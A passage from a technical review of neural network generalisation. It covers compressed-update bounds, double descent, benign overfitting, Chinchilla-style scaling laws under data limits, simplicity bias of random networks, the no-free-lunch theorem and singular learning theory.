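Several of their results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved when fewer than five were trained. The researchers note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, in which case some of the gain could come from drawing out memorised material. They tested only maths, so other subjects may need larger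 updates.

Once the model is frozen, the search for a good update can be simple. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with a method that tries values for the trainable parameters, measures how many problems the model solves, and uses the results to choose the next values, without calculating a gradient. Across 10 models and 2,098 training runs, it generally matched or beat reinforcement learning when there were one to four trainable parameters, using about 30% of the computation.

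The finite-class bound indicates how much the frozen model matters. Training all 7.6 billion parameters at 16 bits each would need about 4.2 trillion examples for a gap of 0.1 at 95% confidence. If the frozen model is taken as given and only the 13 new parameters are unknown, the 7,500 problems in GSM8K are enough. This second figure excludes the examples used in the original training, although the model could not have learned the task from so few problems without them.

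Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the same idea to a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained a larger update with reinforcement learning, trained a TinyLoRA update to imitate it, and then rounded each number in the smaller update to one of five values. The smaller update retained 84–97% of the larger one's accuracy and was on average about 15,000 times more compressible. The bound doesn't depend on how training found the update, so only the size of the final version matters.

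The tests covered maths, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, with between about 439,000 and 2.5 million training problems for each. In all four, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the original model's measured accuracy by 9–51% and was within 6–11% of the updated model's. Ordinary LoRA updates to the same model were too large to give any useful guarantee.

These guarantees cover only new problems from the same source as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues also have not shown that much larger models can be updated as compactly without losing accuracy. The frozen model is part of the prior, so the bound is valid only if developers trained that model independently of the problems used in the bound. This is hard to check when the problems come from public datasets, which may have been in the model's training data.

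## How error changes as networks grow

The bounds in the previous section set an upper limit on a network's error on new data. Researchers can also train networks of many sizes and measure the error directly. The results often differ from the curve that statistics textbooks taught for decades.

### The U-shaped curve and the size of the weights

In the textbook account, a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the number of parameters grows. A model with too few parameters can't fit the real pattern in the data, so adding parameters helps at first. Beyond some point, the model starts to fit accidents of its training set, and its error on new data rises again. Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias, in this third sense of the word, is the error in the average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance is how much the predictions scatter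 around that average. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's warning that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

The U-shaped curve usually uses the number of parameters as its measure of complexity. Peter Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (full version published in 1998) gave an early reason to doubt that choice. It limits the size of the weights instead of their number, by requiring the absolute values of each unit's weights to add up to at most A. If such a network gets most training examples right by a clear margin, the number of examples that guarantees a low error on new data depends on A, on the number of layers and slightly on the number of inputs. It doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, as long as the weights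 stay within the limit. With one hidden layer, the number of examples required grows roughly as A⁶, so doubling A multiplies it by 64.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since a second hidden layer raises the exponent from 6 to 12. Bartlett's theorem shows that a network can have far more parameters than examples and still have a guarantee. But Jiang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the size of the weights is not a reliable substitute for the number of weights.

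### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues measured what happens as models grow beyond the size needed to fit every training example. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. Each model computed N fixed random features of an image, and training adjusted only the weights that combined them. When several sets of weights fitted the data equally well, the researchers chose the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

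Up to 10,000 features, the error on new images followed the U-shaped curve. At 10,000, the model was just large enough to fit all the training data, a size called the interpolation threshold, and it was useless on new images. With more features the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. This fall, rise and second fall is called double descent.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smaller weights. With more features, there are more ways to fit the same data, and some of these use smaller weights and give smoother functions. In an example with 10 data points, the norm of the solution fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve through the points became visibly smoother. They found the same pattern in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in ordinary networks with one hidden layer. With 4,000 images in 10 classes,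 the networks reached the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

In deeper networks the threshold has no fixed relation to the parameter count. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. It depends on the data and the length of training as well as on the network. They propose that error peaks where this number is close to the number of training examples, and three kinds of experiment support them:

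- Widening an image classifier made its error fall, rise and fall again.
- Training one large network for longer did the same, because longer training let it fit more examples.
- Giving some translation models 4.5 times as many sentences made them worse, because the larger dataset moved the threshold up to their size.

The peaks were clearest when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data. With correct labels, the curve for CIFAR-10 had only a plateau, though a peak remained for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Nakkiran and colleagues call their hypothesis informal because they have no principled way to define how close to the threshold is too close.

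### The same curve in linear regression

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from, and simple formulas describe it. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, study n examples with p features each, where the target is

y = β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p + noise

The features are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance σ², and r² is the sum of the squared β's. When many solutions fit the data equally well, the learner takes the one with the smallest norm. Gradient descent reaches this solution if all weights start at zero.

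Let γ = p/n. As n and p grow together, the expected squared error on new inputs, not counting the noise in the new outputs themselves, approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

The terms with σ² are variance, and the term with r² is bias. In the table, σ² = 1 and r² = 5.

| γ | Features for 100 examples | Variance | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
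| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 10 | 0.45 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 200 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.61 |

Near γ = 1, essentially one solution fits the data, and it has to reproduce the noise exactly. That usually takes very large coefficients, which make predictions on new inputs poor. With many more features, the learner can spread the same correction over all of them using small coefficients, so the variance falls.

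The bias, by contrast, grows as features are added above the threshold. A hundred examples provide no information about most directions in a space of 1,000 features, and the smallest-norm solution sets the weights in those directions to zero, losing about nine tenths of the signal. In this example, the error above the threshold reaches its minimum of about 3.5 at γ ≈ 1.8, then rises with further features. Always predicting zero would give an error of 5, and 1,000 features do only slightly better. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal (r² ≤ σ²), no model above the threshold beats predicting zero.

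So double descent doesn't imply that more parameters are better, because in this model the error never gets as low in the second descent as in the first. Hastie and colleagues get a different result when the features are all noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. Each new feature then adds information about those quantities, so the error can keep falling as p grows. They suggest that this case is closer to how neural networks behave.

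The peak can also be avoided with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. With the best penalty, it has lower error than the unpenalised solution at every γ in the model with independent features. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fitted polynomials to several target functions. Below the threshold, they had to choose the number of terms carefully to get good results. Far above it, almost any large number worked, and the result depended instead on how strongly the set-up favoured low powers. Wilson argues that double descent is not peculiar to deep learning, because it also appears in linear models.

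### When fitting the noise does no harm

A model that fits noisy training data perfectly must have learned the noise. This overfitting is benign if the model's predictions are still nearly as good as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for smallest-norm solutions.

The data need to vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others. The learner can pick up the signal from the strong directions, and it fits the noise through tiny adjustments in the weak ones. A new input is unlikely to line up with those adjustments, so they barely affect the prediction for it. This works only if the weak directions greatly outnumber the examples and have fairly similar variances, and if the total variance of the data is small compared with the number of examples.

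If k directions are strong and m weak ones have equal variance, the error due to noise is roughly proportional to

σ²(k/n + n/m)

With 1,000 examples and 10 strong directions, the bracket is 0.02 if there are 100,000 weak directions and 0.51 if there are only 2,000. So having more parameters than examples is necessary in this setting but not enough, because the outcome also depends on how the data vary. The shape of the distribution can matter too. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when the learner minimises the sum of absolute weights instead of squared weights, overfitting can be benign for normally distributed data and not for other data, or the reverse.

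Lavie and colleagues distinguish benign overfitting from two worse kinds. Tempered overfitting leaves the predictions roughly right but less accurate, and catastrophic overfitting, such as that at the peak of double descent, makes them useless. The overfitting looks tempered in the image networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels, since their accuracy declined gradually.

### Scaling laws

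Language models usually operate under different conditions. Developers have mostly trained them on so much text that the model sees each passage about once, so it has little opportunity to memorise. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with the formula

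L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means that it gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%, on a geometric average.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of training it on a finite amount of text. The constants come from fitting the formula to measured losses, and theory doesn't supply them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data reconstructed from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' figures and got

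L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been making their models too large. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. The last three columns show what the refitted formula gives for each model.

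| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. It also beat a 530-billion-parameter model that had trained on 270 billion tokens. According to the refitted formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.95 if it trained on only Gopher's 300 billion tokens.

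A model's parameter count therefore isn't enough to predict its loss. The formula also depends on the amount of data, and its constants hold only for a particular architecture, kind of text and training recipe. Even the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time, can alter the conclusions. For a tenfold increase in computation, an influential earlier study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both by about 3.2 times. They attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

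### How far to trust the curves

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of parameters and training data in three ways, one of which was wrong because the program that searched for the formula's constants stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the resulting constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The refitted formula also gives about 20. The original uncertainty range for one exponent was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms that the range should be more than 40 times wider, and that the advice to scale parameters and data together still stands.

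More generally, very different curves can fit the same measurements. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for all the curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. When extended to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in how much computation a given loss would take. Some of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, but on an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Scaling laws are therefore much safer for comparing models within the measured range than for forecasting far beyond it.

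They also forecast loss rather than ability. Knowing that loss will fall from 2.00 to 1.97 isn't enough to work out which questions a model will start answering correctly.

### When the text runs out

The formula treats every token as new, an assumption that is becoming less realistic. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computation used for training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows about 3%. Developers can repeat their data, within limits. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that up to about four passes through the same text are nearly as good as new text. The gains become small after about 16 passes and end at around 40.

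With little data, larger models can do worse again. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even after the researchers had chosen the best number of passes for each. They then raised weight decay to about 30 times its usual strength for the largest models. The loss now fell steadily with size, following

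L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. This matches the theory of linear regression, where a well-chosen penalty removes the peak. But the formula also implies that no single model trained this way would get below 3.43, however large. Averaging the predictions of just three separately trained 300-million-parameter models did better than that limit. Combining larger models, averaging and strong weight decay was worth about five times as much data.

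Two studies from 2026 explain why the original formula fails here. It adds the costs of limited size and limited data separately, so it predicts that a shortage of data hurts small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the shortage hurts large models more. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting, which in its simplest form is

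P × R × N/U

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them and P is a constant. Doubling the size of the model doubles the cost of each repetition. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual value cut P by about 70%.

For 500 million different tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, the original formula gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and 10 passes, while Lovelace and colleagues' fullest version gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. They trained both models, and the larger one had a perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. So a larger model can be the better choice even when data are scarce, as long as training doesn't repeat the data too often.

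### The same ability with fewer parameters

If more data can make up for fewer parameters, the size needed for a given level of performance isn't fixed. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model with about 12 billion parameters would match Gopher's loss if it trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is a 23-fold reduction in size, at the price of about twice as much computation in training. (The estimate extrapolates well beyond the data behind the formula.)

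The actual models that reach a given score on some tests have shrunk at least as fast. In 2024, Microsoft reported that Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored about 69% on MMLU, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Microsoft trained it on about 3.3 trillion tokens of heavily filtered web pages and text written by other models. Distillation can also shrink a model, by training a small model to imitate a larger one or a group of models. Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight averaged models into a single model the size of one member, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

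The savings don't extend to every ability. In Li's test of obscure facts, described earlier, newer models did hardly any better than older ones of the same size.

"Size" is also ambiguous for many current models. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count includes all the experts, while the active count includes only the parameters that process a given token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. The total determines how much memory the model occupies and limits what it can store, while the active count largely determines the computation per token. Comparing DeepSeek-V3's total count with another model's active count could misstate their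 relative size by a factor of 18.

A network can also reuse its parameters. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from 2025, repeatedly applies a two-layer network to improve its draft answer. With about 7 million parameters, it solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, solved about 16%. The comparison favours the small network, which was trained specifically on puzzles of this type and can do nothing else. Newer language models have also scored far higher. Still, the result shows that a task that is hard for a very large general model may not require a large network.

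### Children and language models

Children learn to speak from far less language than models use. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

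This comparison shows that some learner can become fluent from 100 million words, so language doesn't require trillions, but it doesn't show that a neural network needs 100,000 times as much data to learn the same thing. Developers choose the amount of text to get the best model their budget allows, not to find the minimum for fluency, and the resulting models also learn facts, programming and dozens of languages that no child knows. Children see and touch what people are talking about, and get replies when they speak. They also start with a brain shaped by evolution, much as the 13-parameter update described earlier started from a trained model.

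The amount of data a neural network needs also depends on how training uses that data. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words, which is not far above the number a child encounters. At that scale, making better use of the same text helped as much as having about five times as much data.

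## Inductive bias of the architecture

A penalty on large weights can make a network favour some functions over others, but networks trained without an explicit penalty also generalise. Part of their inductive bias comes from the architecture, and researchers can measure that part before training.

To study a network's parameter-function map, they draw weight settings at random from a stated probability distribution, such as the one developers use for starting weights. The probability that the network then computes the function f is written P(f), and it is the volume of f. (Gradient descent need not find functions in proportion to their volumes, so how closely it does so is a separate question.)

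### A single unit with random weights

P(f) is easiest to study in a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unit has no bias parameter, its inputs are zeros and ones, and reversing the sign of any weight doesn't change the probability of drawing that set of weights. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that the number of input strings for which the unit outputs 1 is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

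The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. With two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, there are four combinations of signs, each with probability ¼:

| Weights | Strings with output 1 | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| −1, 2 | 01, 11 | 2 |
| 1, −2 | 10 | 1 |
| −1, −2 | none | 0 |

The same thing happens with more inputs. Each of the 2ⁿ sign combinations gives a different number of ones.

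With 7 inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128. If all Boolean functions were equally likely, its probability would be 1/2^128. Part of this gap arises because a single unit can compute at most 2^49 of the 2^128 Boolean functions. The functions it can compute also have unequal probabilities. Each possible number of ones has a total probability of 1/128, which is divided among the functions that output that many ones. Only seven of the computable functions output 1 for exactly one string, so their average probability is 1/896. Far more of them output about 64 ones, so their average probability is much lower.

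A function with very few or very many ones has a short description, because a list of the exceptions is enough to specify it. The number of ones is only a rough guide to simplicity, because a function that copies one of its inputs has 64 ones and is also very simple. When Mingard and colleagues sampled random weights, the seven functions that copy an input were the most common functions with 64 ones.

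The result depends on how the inputs are coded. If they are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the total, so the unit always outputs 1 for exactly half of the strings and can never compute a constant function. Adding ReLU layers quickly restores the bias toward constant functions.

### Volume and complexity in a larger network

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10 billion random weight settings for the 2,001-parameter network described earlier and counted how often each function came up. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r was close to

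1/(r × ln 2^128)

This formula has no adjustable constants, and under it the most common function takes up about 1.1% of all weight settings. If the formula holds for all 2^128 functions, which no sample could confirm, about 10^19 of them, or roughly one in 3 × 10^19, take up half of all weight settings.

The common functions were simple. The usual theoretical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string. No program can compute it for every string, so the researchers used an approximation based on Lempel–Ziv compression. They wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs, with the inputs in numerical order, and counted the different "words" a compression algorithm needed for it. A string with a repeating pattern needs few words. The size of the shortest Boolean formula and several other measures gave similar results.

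No function had both a high complexity K(f) and a high probability. The probabilities stayed below a limit of roughly

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a = 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of 1,024.

This bound holds because a common function must have a short description. Someone who knows the network's design could give short code words to common functions, as Morse code does for common letters. A function with a volume of 1/1,000 would then need a code word of only about 10 bits. If the design is easy to describe, a very complex function therefore cannot have a large volume. Equal volumes would also satisfy the bound, so the argument doesn't prove that the volumes are unequal. The theorem about the threshold unit proves this in one simple case, and the sampling experiments found unequal volumes in larger networks.

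The bound also suggests that adding parameters should have little effect on P(f) once a network can compute almost every function. The number of weight settings grows, but simple functions still account for roughly the same share of them.

These volumes can also give guarantees for real data. PAC-Bayes bounds, discussed earlier, depend on the total volume of the weight settings that fit the training labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated this volume for convolutional networks trained on 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two. The bound on the error was 13.4% for handwritten digits, where the actual error was 2.3%, and 48.5% for CIFAR-10, where the actual error was 32.0%. As the researchers randomised more of the labels, the volume fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose with the error. The calculation assumes that training picks functions roughly in proportion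 to their volumes.

### Same parameters, weaker bias

These experiments left open whether the simplicity bias causes good generalisation or merely accompanies it. To find out, researchers had to change the bias without changing the network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this by changing the scale of the random starting weights, as they describe in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the version of their study published in 2025.

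Their network had 7 binary inputs and 10 layers of 40 units that apply the tanh function, which squeezes each unit's total input into the range from −1 to 1. With large weights, most totals are far from zero, so a unit's output is usually close to −1 or 1 and can jump from one to the other after a small change in its inputs. Over many layers, small differences between inputs grow, and the network's function becomes more erratic. Larger weights don't have this effect in ReLU networks. Without bias parameters, scaling up all the weights only multiplies the output by a positive number, which leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged.

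The researchers varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input strings until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks that started with a standard deviation of 8 made many more errors than those that started with 1. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with small starting weights most often learned simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

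The networks with large starting weights still had a simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as an average function. But complex functions are so numerous that even this bias did not make a simple function the likely result. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the bias is slightly weaker and the probability falls as 2^(−0.9K), functions with 100 more bits of complexity are, as a group, 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely, so the great majority of random networks compute complex functions.

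A bias can also be too strong. Mingard proves in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025) that efficient learning requires a ranking like the one Valle Pérez and colleagues found. A flatter ranking leaves some error on new data, while a steeper one makes many target functions too hard to fit.

Another test in the 2025 study capped the complexity of the functions that the learners could return. As the cap rose above the target's complexity, the error rose steadily for a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the data. The error hardly changed for the network with small starting weights, which rarely chose the additional functions.

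Comparing the networks with small and large starting weights is a clean test of whether a count can predict generalisation, because they had the same architecture, number of parameters, training data and training method. Any prediction based only on the number of parameters or possible weight settings would be the same for both, but their errors differed greatly.

Large starting weights also change how training proceeds, so the researchers checked whether the bias was enough to explain the results. They predicted which functions training would find without using the training runs. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity by the chance that such a function would fit the training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of about 0.9^64, or 0.1%.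 The predictions matched the main trends for both kinds of network. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also did worse with larger starting weights, but the researchers couldn't make the same calculation for these larger systems.

In practical networks, training can erase the effect of the starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 image classifiers whose starting weights had different scales. With stochastic gradient descent and small steps, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, even though every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this. But a standard, well-tuned recipe with larger steps and weight decay gave 94.2% accuracy and eliminated the gap between scales.

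These classifiers used batch normalisation, which rescales the totals inside the network and so cancels much of the effect of the weights' scale on the function. The differences in accuracy therefore probably came more from the course of training than from P(f). Changing the starting weights does not necessarily test the architecture's bias, which is why the prediction step in the study of Boolean functions is important.

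### Activation functions and other design choices

A unit's activation function is the rule it applies to its total, such as ReLU or tanh. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared activation functions and other design choices in networks with random weights. They gave each network two inputs, evaluated it on a grid of points and treated the result as a greyscale image. They then measured how quickly the image varied from place to place and how well it compressed.

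| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Width | Other activation functions, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the bias parameters | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | More layers |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | | Multiplying internal values together |

Some of these effects depend on the activation function. ReLU networks computed simple functions regardless of their depth or weight size, while in tanh and sine networks both factors changed the complexity of the functions considerably. Width had no effect in any of the networks, even though widening a network adds more parameters than almost any other change.

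Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. It adds up sine waves of many frequencies, and its weights set the strength of each wave. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but it is practically useless on new data.

Language models have a similar bias before training. With random weights, GPT-2, a transformer OpenAI released in 2019, generated fairly repetitive sequences of 100 tokens. Replacing its activation function with sine or tanh made the sequences more complex, while ReLU made them simpler.

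Researchers have also tried to explain why some functions take up more volume than others. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights that enter a unit and halving those that leave it changes the weights but not the function. This step can be repeated without limit, so the set of weight settings that produce a function can extend to infinity. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, compared such infinite sets by adding a penalty on large weights and letting it shrink towards zero.

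Duplication of this kind doesn't always create a bias. For the function f(x) = uvx, with two parameters u and v, every value of the product uv has the same relative volume. In networks made of two square matrices, however, functions that ignore or nearly ignore some input directions get more volume. In ReLU networks, the calculation favours inactive units. If training adds constant random noise, then for some losses the network's output eventually stays near zero almost all the time, whatever the data. The researchers call this "heat death".

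### When a preference for simplicity hurts

A simplicity bias helps only when the target is simple in the same sense. Teney and colleagues trained networks on lists of whole numbers. The task was, in effect, to determine whether the remainder of the list's sum after division by M was in the lower half of its range. Smaller values of M make the answer switch more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4 they could still fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers had tuned them toward more complex functions.

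The bias can also lead a network to learn the wrong pattern. In a second experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour, the easier pattern. Networks with a moderate preference for complexity were best at using the digit, and those with a stronger preference did worse.

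In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a search procedure to design an activation function for each dataset. The search looked for the curve with which networks, trained from new random weights, performed best on held-out examples. For image classification, the new curves hardly improved on ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that many networks already use.

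The gains were larger when the network had to predict a digit's value as a number from the same images. The new activation functions also improved results on 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, closing the gap with decision trees, which often do better than neural networks on such data. In a spreadsheet, a small change to one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, whereas similar images usually have the same label. On arithmetic tasks, the new functions could remove the delay known as grokking. The improved networks generally computed more complex functions than ReLU networks.

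### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no inductive bias is best for every target. Of the Boolean functions that fit a set of training examples, half output 1 for any given unseen string and half output 0. Averaged over all these functions, every learner therefore gets 50% of unseen strings right, whether it is a ReLU network, a network with large starting weights or random guessing. Any accuracy a learner gains on simple targets is offset by an equal total loss on the others.

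The conclusion depends on giving every target function the same weight in the average. Fewer than 2^100 descriptions are shorter than 100 bits, so fewer than one in 268 million of the 2^128 functions has such a description. Almost the entire average comes from functions with no pattern to learn. The theorem would rule out a general-purpose learner that works well in practice only if real problems resembled this average.

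Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it well. A preference for low complexity is enough to learn low-complexity data, so a single learner can do well on a wide range of problems. The no free lunch theorem neither supports nor contradicts this empirical claim.

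### The learning coefficient

P(f) measures the volume of weight settings that compute exactly the same function. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss. For a small ε, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to

ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

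The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. The smaller λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks. The following losses each have two parameters, drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1:

| Loss | Where the loss is zero | Share of settings with a loss of at most 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | At one point | 0.008% | 1 |
| w₁² | Along a line | 1% | ½ |
| w₁²w₂² | Along two crossing lines | 5.6% | ½ |

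The learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters in any regular model. Neural networks are singular, because many of their weight settings compute the same function. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that λ is less than half the parameter count in singular models, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters.

When the number of examples n is large, a Bayesian learner, which weights each parameter setting by how well it explains the data, has an expected excess loss of about λ/n on new data. A network with a million parameters and a λ of 500 would therefore generalise about as well as a regular model with 1,000 parameters.

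### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse, one of the researchers who proved the result about the threshold unit, doubts that singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalise. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he points out that a low learning coefficient does not guarantee a simple function. The theorems apply to a very broad range of models, including some that would generalise badly from small amounts of data. Predicting which functions a learner prefers requires knowing its parameter-function map and its starting distribution over weights, and the theory is deliberately general about both.

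Skalse illustrates this with a polynomial whose coefficients are products of one to five parameters, and says that x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient (λ) than simpler solutions. The example doesn't quite work, because if the data determine all five coefficients, each adds ½ to λ no matter how many parameters are multiplied to form it. The constant function 1 and x⁴ then both have λ = 5/2.

But other models do have the property. Take

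f(x) = ax² + (1 − a)bx

This model computes x² when a = 1, for any b, so λ = ½. It computes the zero function only when a and b are both 0, so λ = 1. The theory correctly implies that settings that nearly compute x² take up more volume than settings that nearly compute zero, although most people would call zero the simpler function.

In the discussion below the post, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, accepted that such models exist but replied that the learning coefficient measures something different from Kolmogorov complexity. The learning coefficient describes how hard it is to improve a nearly correct weight setting within a particular model, while Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function itself. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) also treats them as separate notions of simplicity.

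Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, though some gaps remain, such as whether results for unlimited data apply to real datasets. He agreed that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, but he thinks it makes that question more precise, because one can now ask why networks trained on such data have low learning coefficients. Skalse said this description matched his criticism.

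Skalse prefers the explanation based on P(f), in which simple functions have much larger volumes and training is roughly like drawing at random from the weight settings that fit the data. Another commenter objected that this is already close to the definition of the learning coefficient, which also measures how rare good weight settings are. Skalse believes that low learning coefficients and simple functions usually go together in neural networks, but he argues that this is a fact about neural networks that the general theorems don't establish, and that the theorems add little to the explanation once one assumes it.

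## Inductive bias of gradient descent

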